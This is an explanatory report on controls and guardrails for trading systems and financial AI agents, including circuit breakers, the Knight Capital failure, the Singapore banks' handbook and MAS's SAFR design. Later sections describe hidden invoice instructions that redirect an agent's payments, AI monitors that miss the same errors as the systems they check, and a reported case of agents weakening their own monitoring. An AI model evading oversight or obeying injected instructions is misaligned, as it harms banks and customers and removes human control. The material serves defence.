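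At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built the pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010).

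After the pause, prices steadied and then began to rise. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on anyone finding the algorithm and switching it off. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME had an interest in praising its own mechanism. But *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), also treated the pause as evidence that stopping a market can help by giving traders time to rethink and algorithms time to reset.

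A pause cuts the loss rate in the formula to zero while people and their software decide what to do. Knight's technicians, by contrast, had to look for the fault while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

Five seconds is still very little time for a person. Members of an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The pause also did not fully restore the market. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

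The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for as little as a penny because the only offers left were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept. That month the SEC told Congress that it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. The United States also has market-wide circuit breakers, which now halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and 15 minutes was long enough for people to read the news and talk to one another.

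### How trading rules changed

After the crash, regulators wrote more of these ideas into law. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders of the wrong size or price, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The firm's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

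The EU's version is more detailed. Since 2018, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have the controls in the table.

| Control | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch limits | Restricts a new algorithm's orders, positions, instruments and trading venues | Choose the limits and authorise the launch |
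| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a price range | Set the range for each instrument |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Authorise rare exceptions, which risk staff must verify |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | Decide when to switch it back on |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of the event | Investigate, and withdraw from the market if necessary |
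| Kill functionality | Cancels any or all orders that have not yet traded | Decide when to use it and deal with what remains |

Some of these controls would not have helped Knight. Its 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of single orders would not have stopped them. Knight already had a price collar, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the damage. A throttle would have worked much better because it counts repetitions. So would a simple comparison of the router's incoming and outgoing orders, since a router that works properly would not turn 212 orders into millions.

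A throttle can also stop a healthy system. If a firm sets the limit just above an ordinary day's trading, the throttle will disable the algorithm on the busiest day of the year, when customers most need to trade. EU firms must test each year whether their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months, and the results are a reasonable guide for setting the throttle.

The kill switch needs preparation. The EU rule requires a firm to be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order, since otherwise it could stop one faulty algorithm only by cancelling all its orders. If Knight had cancelled all its orders after 20 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions from trades already made. A sudden stop may also add to the risk, for instance if an algorithm has bought shares but not yet made the offsetting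 sale. Firms must therefore plan how to shut down without disrupting the market and how to manage the positions that remain.

Exchanges need their own kill switch in case a trading firm's systems stop responding. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/584, EU trading venues must limit how many orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's outstanding orders, including at the member's request.

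Rules like these help only if firms ask how their own systems could fail. The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the router failed. When preparing for the rule, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router went wrong. Nine months before the failure, another Knight desk had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

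After a mistaken Citigroup order caused a brief market fall in 2022, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often differed between firms and were not always robust.

### Controls on trading systems that learn

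Many trading algorithms now use machine learning, but a cap on order value blocks an oversized order whether a fixed formula or a neural network produced it. The cap works even if nobody understands the model, so the older trading controls suit AI quite well.

When a model keeps learning, it is harder to know whether last year's tests still apply. In ESMA's view, retraining a machine-learning component may be a material change that calls for new testing. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A firm that retrains a model every week could compare each new version with the last one it tested in full, as well as with the previous week's.

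Under ESMA's briefing, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity of an order, so a firm cannot avoid the controls by having a trader authorise each one. This is the right approach, since a trader who authorises hundreds of orders an hour is unlikely to have examined them all. ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

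The most thorough human check may come before a system starts trading, when people have more time to decide than they would while monitoring it live. In a case study from the FSB's June draft, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and tested it against the simpler model already in use. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process after launch. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model, a decision its staff could take weeks to make.

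### The jobs that people keep

People can set limits that cap losses however slowly anyone reacts. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, an enforced limit of $50 million on the firm's unexpected positions would have held the loss to about $3.5 million. To choose a limit, people must judge how much the firm can afford to lose and how much genuine business it is willing to interrupt.

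Once the system is running, people are more useful watching overall figures than single decisions, because nobody can follow 1,500 trades a second. One person can watch the firm's total position, the number of orders per customer request and the share of payments that the fraud model declines. A screen should show each figure beside its limit, which Knight's screen did not do. The EU rule requires both the trader in charge and independent risk staff to monitor trading as it happens, so that at least one person watching does not earn a bonus from the algorithm's profits.

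Halting is a harder decision, because staff have to act before they know what is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a firm $200,000 in lost business, while a real fault costs $10 million a minute. Waiting another minute to settle the question is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is below about 2%. Most people would want to be much surer than that before shutting down a trading desk, especially if their manager might blame them for a false alarm. Firms should therefore write the conditions for a stop in advance and promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

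AI agents make this more urgent. The FSB warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that staff may be unaware of an agent's actions or unable to step in quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). CNA reports that the FSB's final text calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. When a decision takes half a second, people have no time to approve it, so the extra oversight has to go into setting limits, testing the system and being ready to stop it.

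After a system is stopped, people have to repair the damage, which can take much longer than the incident. A broker has to sell what it should not have bought, and a bank whose fraud model has declined thousands of good payments has to contact the customers and release their accounts. Staff also have to find the fault. Knight tried to do this in a live system, and its experience strongly supports testing a repair on a separate copy first.

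### Should AI monitor AI?

One response to the shortage of reviewers is to rely more on AI-in-the-loop oversight, in which a second AI system monitors the first. In its draft, the FSB accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or performed by AI, though firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are themselves experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another.

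Automated monitoring is useful mostly because AI agents can take more actions than people can check. Suppose a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. At four minutes each, checking every action would take about 1,111 reviewers. Now suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. It raises 900 true alerts and 990 false ones, which about 21 reviewers can handle, but it misses 100 errors. Software can also check every line of an agent's activity log and detect, for example, that an agent working on one customer's complaint has opened the records of 50 others.

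In its response to the draft, GFMA asked the FSB to cover continuous monitoring of AI systems after launch, arguing that approval beforehand is not enough for systems whose abilities may change. Knight's missing alerts support this argument.

The monitor may make the same mistake as the system it checks. The figure of 100 missed errors assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching every error. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 errors come from something that misleads both systems, such as an unusual way of writing dates. If the monitor catches none of these and 90% of the other 700, 370 errors get through instead of 100. The bank could not tell this from its alerts, which would fall from 1,890 to 1,620 and might look like an improvement.

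Using a different model for the monitor should help, but it is hard to know how much. GFMA points out that most of the large language models financial firms use come from a few providers, which do not share their training data or testing methods. A bank that buys its agent from one provider and its monitor from another may therefore be unable to find out whether both were trained on much the same text. The FSB's draft suggests that comparing two models is most helpful when they use different data or methods. A monitor that counts payments and adds up their value differs far more from a language model than a second language model does. Hidden instructions in an invoice also cannot affect it, because it does not read the invoice.

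A monitor that only sends alerts still depends on how quickly a person responds. If it spots a bad instant payment after one second and a person reads the alert after three minutes, the money has already gone. To prevent the loss, the monitor must be able to block the payment itself, but then its false alarms hurt customers directly. In the example above, they would block 990 correct actions a day.

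A cautious bank could let the monitor pause an action or reduce an agent's powers, but never approve anything or raise a limit. A mistaken pause causes some delay and annoyance, but a person can undo it, which may not be possible with a mistaken approval. The bank would also need to test the monitor by planting errors for it to catch, as it would with a human reviewer.

### When many firms' systems act alike

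Even a firm with excellent controls cannot prevent trouble that many firms cause together. Suppose ten firms each limit their algorithms to selling $200 million of shares a minute. If similar models react the same way to the same news, the firms may try to sell $2 billion in a minute when buyers want only $500 million, and prices collapse even though every firm has stayed within its limit.

The flash crash was partly a problem of this kind. According to FOW, between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trying to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 more E-Mini contracts than they bought, while those trying to increase theirs took only about 50,000. The fund manager's algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales.

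Safety controls can add to the problem. One firm's kill switch has little effect on the market when it withdraws that firm's orders, but the CFTC and SEC found that a crisis can develop when many firms withdraw at once, because too few buyers remain. Each firm may be right to protect itself, yet shares can still end up trading for a penny. Firms' own switches therefore do not replace market-wide ones, which let exchanges pause trading for everyone together.

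AI could make such moments more common if firms come to rely on the same models and data. The FSB's draft warned of this, and GFMA says authorities should examine risks including herding and the simultaneous failure of similar models in a crisis. GFMA also wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a risk to the whole system instead of leaving each firm to manage it. That would suit its members, but a bank cannot see which models its competitors use or what they are about to sell.

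Supervisors can ask all firms which models they use for trading and lending decisions. They could then give several firms the same hypothetical crisis and see how many of their systems sell the same assets. Stopping a shared model in a real crisis would be harder than pausing a market, because if 50 banks used one provider's model and the provider switched it off, all 50 would lose it at once.

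## What counts as a guardrail?

In finance, a "guardrail" can be a public rule that binds a whole industry, a policy or limit that a firm sets for itself, or a technical check on what an AI system takes in, puts out or does. The rule that halts US share trading after a 7% fall is a public rule. A bank's decision that its chatbot should never give tax advice is a company policy, and software that withholds any answer about tax is a technical check.

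A firm can have one kind of guardrail without another. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit, for example, was a guardrail in the company sense, but no software enforced it.

### From road barriers to software

Politicians and officials borrowed the word "guardrail" from mountain roads to describe laws that leave an industry free within certain limits, but the word does not show how binding those limits are. In September 2024, for example, the Australian government published ten voluntary guardrails for organisations that use AI and proposed a similar mandatory set for high-risk uses. Both sets included keeping records and making sure that people could intervene. The government dropped its plan for the mandatory set in December 2025.

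Financial planners use the word more exactly. In 2006 Jonathan Guyton and William Klinger published rules, which planners now call guardrails, for how much retirees can safely spend from their savings. A retiree who has $1 million and spends $50,000 a year starts by spending 5% of their savings. If markets fall and the savings drop below about $833,000, that $50,000 becomes more than 6% of what is left and, under the rules, the retiree cuts spending by 10%. The retiree knows in advance when to cut and by how much, but nothing forces them to do it.

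Software can enforce the limit automatically. Amazon's cloud business launched a service in 2019 with "guardrails" for companies that rent many accounts on its computers. Some guardrails blocked forbidden actions, such as tampering with an activity log, and others only reported them. Amazon now mostly calls them controls.

Large language models gave developers a new reason to use the word "guardrail". An ordinary payment program can do only what its code provides for, but an LLM will respond to almost any request, so developers want something outside the model to limit what it does. In April 2023 the chip company Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, free software that sits between a language model and its users and can, for instance, keep a bank's chatbot from discussing politics. Amazon and OpenAI later used the name for similar features. A compliance officer and a software developer at the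 same bank may therefore mean quite different things by "guardrails".

### The Singapore banks' handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) tries to define "guardrail" for banks. Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan, based it on their experience with more than 30 uses of generative AI. The handbook is dated May 2025, but the association published it on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

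It defines guardrails first as "pre-established guidelines and processes" that act as a "safety net" against potential risks, and then as "measures" that address specific risks. "Pre-established" excludes whatever staff improvise after something has gone wrong. The other terms are broad. A guideline may be no more than a sentence in a manual. A safety net catches someone who has already fallen, so the first definition covers limiting damage as well as preventing it. "Measures" could include nearly anything a bank does about risk.

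The handbook's nine guardrails are therefore a mixed group. The last column of the table shows which ones restrict the AI system while it is working.

| Guardrail | Type | What a bank might do | Does it limit the working system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Whole bank | Keep a list of its AI uses and train staff | No |
| Filtering and control | Technical | Screen requests and answers, and reject some | Yes |
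| Customised model design | Technical | Retrain a model on the bank's own examples, or choose a smaller one | Partly; it changes what the model tends to do |
| Red teaming | Technical | Have testers try to provoke harmful answers | No |
| Prompt design | Technical | Add instructions and sample answers to each request | Only if the model follows them |
| Monitoring and validation | Process | Measure accuracy and bias before and after launch | Only if a bad result triggers a response |
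| Human-in-the-loop moderation | Process | Have staff check some or all outputs | Only if the output waits for the check |
| User feedback | Process | Let users report wrong answers | No |
| User transparency and consent | Process | Label AI content and warn that it may be wrong | No |

Filtering is the only one of the nine that clearly sets a limit on the system. Red teaming is valuable, but it gives the bank a list of weaknesses, and the bank still has to build something that blocks them. With a warning label, the system can still make the same mistake, and the customer has to notice it.

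The association does not expect every bank to use all nine. A simple internal tool may need only a few of the cheaper ones, while a complex system that talks to customers may need the full set. The handbook advises banks to give up any use of AI that is not worth the cost of running it responsibly.

The handbook's nine guardrails are general approaches, and its 44 numbered controls describe how to carry them out. One control under filtering, for instance, is a tool that checks an answer before the user sees it and can reject the request, produce a new answer or add a warning. A bank that reports having all nine guardrails might have installed most of the 44 controls or only a dozen, so a supervisor would learn more by asking which controls are running.

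### Narrower definitions

The *Glossary of AI Terms* from Harvard's Belfer Center defines guardrails as "Controls applied before or after model generation to reduce harmful outputs or misuse". Here a guardrail is one kind of control, whereas the Singapore handbook uses the term as a heading with controls listed under it. A guideline alone would not qualify under the glossary's definition. The definition also places guardrails at the model's input and output, which excludes staff training, red teaming and changes to the model itself. The glossary's examples are blocking certain inputs, redacting sensitive text and enforcing logging. Logging fits the definition less well than the other two, because a log reduces harm only if somebody reads it or software reacts to it.

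This definition suits a chatbot better than an agent. An invoice agent can do harm by paying the wrong supplier, even if everything it writes is harmless. This limitation is becoming more important for financial firms. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, though 29% were only piloting them, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

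In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, suggests that firms consider guardrails or other mechanisms to restrict what AI agents do or decide. It lists human review of agents and tracking of their actions as separate considerations. Under this wording, a cap on the size of an agent's trades would be a guardrail, but a training course for the traders who use the agent would not, because it doesn't restrict what the agent does.

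The US AI Lexicon, an optional vocabulary for financial firms, also covers "guardrails", according to *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen. ZwillGen expects people to cite the Lexicon as evidence of what counts as reasonable AI governance, but advises firms to resist any argument that its definitions set a binding standard of care, and to adapt them before putting them in a contract. A bank that buys an AI system should make sure the contract states what the software will block. If the contract promises only "industry-standard guardrails", the vendor could argue that a line in the user manual is enough.

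The FSB's June draft uses "guardrail" several times without defining it. Its 24-term glossary also omits "control" and "human oversight". The executive summary says that six of the sound practices, from risk assessment to human oversight, give each use of AI "proportionate guardrails", which is about as broad as the Singapore definition. Elsewhere in the draft, the people in command of an AI system set its guardrails, which sounds more like limits on the system. DIGIT's summary of the 12 practices in October's final text mentions controls but not guardrails.

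### Policies, limits and appetite for risk

Financial firms already had terms for their restraints, so "guardrail" is useful only if it adds something to them. One such term is the risk appetite statement, which sets out how much of each kind of risk a firm's board will accept. The board of the bank with the invoice agent, for example, might accept losses of up to €100,000 a year from mistaken payments by AI. That limit guides managers, but it cannot stop a payment.

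Managers then write a policy that tells staff how to stay within that appetite. The policy might allow the agent to pay only suppliers the bank has already checked. Staff can break the policy, and the agent may never have received it. Even if the developers copy it into the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it.

The policy becomes a guardrail, in the technical sense, when the payment system rejects any payment to an account that is not in the supplier file. The agent can still propose such a payment but cannot make it. FSB officials also write about boundaries for agents. A boundary is the point where the agent should stop, and the guardrail is whatever stops it there.

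"Control" is the widest of these terms. The supplier check, the accountant's evening comparison of records and a refund to an overcharged customer are all controls. If the bank called them all guardrails, it would have no separate word for the few that stop the agent automatically.

### Is a human reviewer a guardrail?

The Singapore banks count human review as a guardrail, while FINRA and the Belfer Center list it separately. There is a reasonable case for counting it. A risk manager wants one list of everything that can stop an AI system's mistake from causing a loss, and an approver who refuses a bad payment prevents a loss just as a payment cap does.

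But software limits and human approvers need different tests. Suppose the bank sends 100 test drafts of €25,001 to its payment system, which should hold anything above €25,000 for approval. If the system holds all 100, it will almost certainly hold the next one, as long as nobody changes the software. An approver who catches 60 of 100 planted errors this month may catch only 40 in a busier month, and two approvers may get quite different results. A bank that lists both together as guardrails may assume that the approver is as consistent as the software.

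The bank may also count the same protection more than once. It might report that three guardrails protect every large payment, counting the €25,000 threshold and each of the two approvers. The threshold only delays the payment and does not affect whether it is correct. If both approvers rely on the same misleading summary, they are likely to miss the same error, so the payment has little more protection than a single approver would give it.

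It is clearer to treat the software that holds the payment as a guardrail and the approval as human oversight. The approval triggers in the final FSB text fit this division well, because a trigger can be a guardrail even though a person makes the decision that follows.

Human review in the Singapore handbook is also looser than approval, since it includes checking a random sample of outputs and checking outputs after the fact.

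### What a guardrail needs before anyone can test it

Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, urged it to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". One of the response's proposals is that a firm set a maximum time between the decision to deactivate a high-risk agent and the moment when it is fully off, then test whether it can meet that time. No test can show that a promise to shut an agent down "promptly" is false, but with a limit of 60 seconds, the firm has clearly failed if the agent makes another payment after 61 seconds.

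Any guardrail needs a detailed definition, starting with the behaviour it covers. A limit on "payments" might or might not include refunds, changes to a standing order or draft payments that somebody else will release. If the wording leaves this open, the developer will decide while writing the code, and the risk manager may not find out.

A tester also needs a threshold, meaning a number or a condition that is either true or false. For AI that summarises documents, the Association of Banks in Singapore recommends "low thresholds" for toxic language but gives no figures. Omitting them is sensible in a handbook for banks with different customers and models, but each bank then has to choose its own number. A stricter threshold usually blocks more harmless cases as well as more harmful ones.

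The automatic response is what the software does when the system reaches the threshold. It can reject the action, hold it for a person to review or reduce the system's powers. If a model's performance drops, the Singapore handbook's options include returning to manual work, switching to a backup model and restoring an older version. An alert alone is a weak response because people can ignore it, as happened with 97 emails at Knight.

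A guardrail needs an owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for it. Otherwise, a cap that suited a trial with 50 invoices may still be in place when the agent handles 3,000, or a developer may raise it to clear a backlog. The owner should not be able to change the guardrail alone, for the same reason that a clerk cannot approve their own payment.

The last requirement is a record of what the guardrail did. According to ZwillGen, the most common compliance failure in AI governance is that a firm cannot show what it decided, who decided it, on what basis and with what testing. The record should include the actions the guardrail allowed as well as those it blocked. If a cap has blocked nothing for a year, a reviewer needs the full record to tell whether the agent stayed below the cap or somebody had switched it off.

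### "The agent must act prudently with payments"

Suppose the bank lets its invoice agent pay small bills by itself, and its policy says that "the agent must act prudently with payments". An auditor cannot test this. If the agent pays a €480 bill twice, the head of payments may call it imprudent, while the developer points out that both amounts were small and the supplier was genuine. A testable version might look like this:

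| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour covered | Every payment that the agent starts without a person's approval |
| Threshold | At most €500 per invoice, adding together all payments for that invoice; at most €20,000 in any 24 hours; nothing to an account that the bank added or changed in the past ten days |
| Automatic response | The payment system rejects the payment and sends the invoice to a clerk; after three rejections in an hour, it suspends the agent's power to pay |
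| Owner | The head of payments, who reviews the limits every three months; a second manager must approve any change |
| Record | The time, amount, account, result, and version of the agent and limits for every attempt; the bank keeps this for seven years |

An auditor can check these limits in an afternoon on a separate copy of the payment system. Each test below starts with no earlier payments on record and, unless otherwise noted, uses an account that has been in the supplier file for years.

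| What the auditor tries | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A payment of €500.00 | The system pays it |
| A payment of €500.01 | The system rejects it |
| Two payments of €300 for the same invoice | The system pays the first and rejects the second |
| Forty payments of €500 for different invoices, then one of €1, all within an hour | The system pays the forty and rejects the €1 |
| A payment of €50 to an account that changed yesterday | The system rejects it |
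| Three forbidden payments within an hour, then a permitted one | The system rejects all four |

The test with two payments of €300 is there because an agent may split a bill to get under a limit. The auditor should also confirm that a clerk received each rejected invoice and that the record matches what happened.

These tests show whether the guardrail works as written, but the bank also has to check that its limits are sensible. If the agent pays 900 small bills a month, averaging €180, it spends about €5,400 a day. A cap of €20,000 in any 24 hours leaves room for busy days. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent could pay out at most €60,000 in those 63 hours, which is within the €100,000 a year that the board will tolerate. A second weekend like that would take the bank over the board's limit, so the head of payments might lower the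 cap or have somebody check the totals on Sundays.

The bank can estimate the number of false positives by running last year's bills through the new limits before launch. If the limits would have blocked 108 genuine bills out of 10,800, clerks can expect about nine a month. At ten minutes each, that is an hour and a half a month, which is little work for this much protection. If the figure were 900 a year, the bank would probably want to check which limit was blocking so many.

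The new version leaves out some of what "prudently" meant. A dishonest supplier that has been on file for years could bill €450 for work it never did, and the payment would meet all three thresholds. The bank could also require a record of the finished work, but a supplier might then persuade an employee to sign for work that nobody did. The bank can keep the old sentence in its policy so that staff know what the limits are for and have a reason to write new ones, but it should not list the sentence as a guardrail.

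## How do guardrails work inside a financial AI system?

Guardrails in a financial AI system check incoming material, requests for data or tools, answers and attempted actions. Some are fixed rules, such as a cap of €500 per invoice, which give the same result every time but fail in cases nobody foresaw. Others are classifiers, models that learn from past examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. A classifier can handle wording its developers never saw, but it sometimes blocks harmless text or lets harmful text through. The bank has to choose the score above which the classifier blocks text.

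The bank's invoice agent, which pays bills of up to €500 by itself and drafts larger payments for approval, works behind both kinds.

### Checking what arrives

The mail system first applies fixed rules to an email from the cash-machine contractor, checking that the sender is a registered supplier and that the attachment is a PDF. These rules are dependable and take little computing power, but they don't help if a criminal is writing from the contractor's real account.

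A classifier then reads the invoice, including any text too small or pale for a person to notice, and scores how likely it is to contain instructions aimed at the agent. An invoice with a high score goes to a clerk. The classifier may stop a genuine reminder that demands payment at once, and it may miss a hidden instruction in unfamiliar wording. Determined attackers can evade filters, so the bank should assume some hostile text will reach the agent.

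*A2AS* (2025) describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in an invoice makes an AI assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. One countermeasure in the paper is to label the invoice's text as untrusted with markers. Software can add the markers every time, but they work only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. Two other countermeasures, read-only access for the assistant and a person's confirmation of bank details, still help when the model follows the hidden instruction.

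### Restricting data and tools

Each time the agent tries to open a record or use another program, software applies a fixed rule by checking the request against a list of what the agent's login may do. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders and the supplier file. It has no reason to open payroll records or change a supplier's bank details, so its login should allow neither. The list protects against mistakes as well as attacks.

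The usual weakness is a permission list that grants too much access. A developer might give the agent the whole document store because sorting the folders would take a week. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read employees' home addresses and email suppliers can leak the addresses.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a model under an attacker's complete control by inserting malicious requests directly into its work. Eighteen attacks got past the enforced limits across four kinds of task, including banking. Four of them did so because the rules did not cover a particular combination of actions.

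### Checking what the agent produces

Before the payment system accepts a draft payment, software compares the supplier, amount and account number with the bank's own records. This exact comparison is a fixed rule, and it fails mainly when the bank's record is also wrong. Free text is harder to check. If the agent writes that the contractor finished a repair on 3 November, the bank might use a second language model to judge whether the engineer's report supports that claim. This second model, a classifier, may accept a false sentence because the wording resembles the report.

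The agent also answers suppliers' emails, so the bank needs to stop it from giving advice it shouldn't. Suppose a supplier asks whether dating an invoice in January would delay a tax bill. A rule that blocks any reply containing the word "tax" would also block "the total includes value added tax", and it would miss "January would suit your accounts better". A classifier that filters replies based on the meaning of the whole text should do better on both, but it will still misclassify some replies.

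Detecting personal data requires both methods. An international bank account number has a country code, a fixed length for each country and two check digits, so a simple rule can recognise one and blank it out with few mistakes. A rule of this kind can't detect that the sentence "our engineer is still in hospital" reveals something about a person's health.

A system that checks incoming requests still needs these output checks. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, assembled 1,020 finance questions with AI-written answers and had three experts judge them against Chinese financial rules. In about 3% of the pairs, the question was harmless but the answer broke a rule, so a filter that checks only questions would have no basis for blocking them.

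### Limiting what the agent can do

The payment system checks each payment against fixed rules, regardless of what the agent has written about it. These rules are the payee list, the caps of €500 per invoice and €20,000 a day, and dual authorisation for larger payments.

Even simple rules can fail. Suppose the agent has a daily limit of €20,000 and has already paid out €19,600 when two copies of it each submit a €400 bill at the same moment. If the system checks both bills before it updates the total, each appears to fit within the limit, and the bank pays out €20,400. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the first €400 before it checks the second bill. Dual authorisation has a different weakness. Software can confirm that two people clicked "accept" but not that either of them read the invoice.

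A payment can also pass every check and still be wrong by the time the money moves. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual's draft proposal for a technical standard, lists several ways this could happen. One agent might obtain approval and another carry out the payment, or somebody might resubmit a used instruction through a second payment provider. An agent authorized to pay invoices might use that authority to run payroll, or the bank might withdraw its approval of an account after the check but before the payment. The system that moves the money should therefore run the last check immediately before doing so, on the exact payment about to go out.

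### Keeping a record

Logging software records each request, each check and the result. It does not evaluate requests or block them by itself, but the bank can add a fixed rule that no payment goes out until its entry is in the log. Staff can use the log to trace a mistake and work out which other payments it affected.

A log is least useful when the agent writes it, because an agent that has misread an invoice will record the misreading as fact. The payment system and the other programs the agent uses should therefore keep their own records. If the agent takes 200 steps for each of 3,000 invoices a month, the log gains 600,000 entries, and the bank needs software to pick out the few worth reading. The log will also contain account numbers and names, so it needs its own access restrictions.

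### Why a limit is stronger than an instruction

The simplest way to restrict the agent is to add a rule, such as "never pay more than €500 without approval", to the text the model receives with each invoice. But a language model chooses each next word according to probabilities, so the instruction makes a forbidden payment less likely without ruling it out. If the agent follows the rule 99.9% of the time, it will break it about three times in 3,000 invoices, and an instruction hidden in an invoice could make violations much more frequent. The payment system only compares the payment with the limit, and nothing written in the invoice can change how it does so.

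*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), sets out a three-layer model. In the first layer, the agent works out what to pay and when. In the second, fixed rules either authorise the agent's proposal or send it back. The third moves the money without reinterpreting anything. The agent's authority comes from a mandate, a digitally signed record of what it may do, which can include spending limits and permitted recipients.

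Davidovic and Tourpe offer the model as a design principle, not a description of how all payment systems work. They also point out that under most legal regimes for payments, each payment should trace back to an instruction from the account holder, but an agent's payment may trace back only to a general mandate. If the payment is wrong, the bank and the customer may disagree about whether the customer authorised it.

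An agent must also be unable to change its own limits. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An invoice agent that could edit the payment system's settings might raise the €500 cap to clear a backlog, so the bank should keep those settings behind a login the agent never uses.

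Instructions are still worth writing because they cover matters that no simple rule captures, such as how to word an apology to a supplier. An agent whose instructions state the payment cap should also propose fewer payments that the system has to reject.

### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a design that places enforced checks between an agent's decision and its execution. Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published it in July 2026 with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is an industry white paper, not supervisory guidance.

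Authorisation starts before the agent acts, when the bank enters it in a register and writes down its mandate. King Yew C, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, suggests that for software to check a mandate, it should contain a cap for each transaction and for a period, the permitted actions and recipients, an expiry date, the agent's identity, and the condition for referring a transaction to a person. The invoice agent's mandate might contain its existing payment limits and expire at the end of June.

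Now suppose the agent wants to pay a locksmith €430. It submits what SAFR calls a governance envelope, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the software checks the agent's identity against the register before it evaluates anything else.

It then retrieves the applicable rules from the controls repository, a rulebook that the bank assembles from its policies, the law, the terms of its products and users' mandates. Some of these controls are fixed, such as limits on exposure. Others assess things like the quality of the agent's evidence, and *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) explains that these are often statistical. SAFR therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty of classifiers, and a bank that adopts it still needs to know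 which of its controls can give wrong results in normal operation.

A component called the disposition engine applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The table gives an example of each for the invoice agent.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The payment goes ahead | €430 to a locksmith who has been on file for years, for a bill that matches the order |
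| Observe | The payment goes ahead, and the software flags it for monitoring | The locksmith's third bill in a month, when one is normal |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The contractor's €48,200 bill |
| Deny | The software refuses the payment | €430 to an account that is not in the supplier file |

The choice depends on how easily the bank could reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly customers could suffer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action looks. The bank has to decide how to turn these factors into thresholds.

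Escalation is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, while "observe" only lets a person correct the payment afterwards. The white paper criticises how firms now escalate cases, often by an email or dashboard flag with no deadline or audit record. A firm that sets a deadline also has to decide what happens when it passes. An invoice can stay in the queue until someone answers, but an order to sell falling shares may cost money every minute it is delayed.

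Finally, the audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and how long each stage took. The software can add entries but not change old ones, and any tampering leaves a trace.

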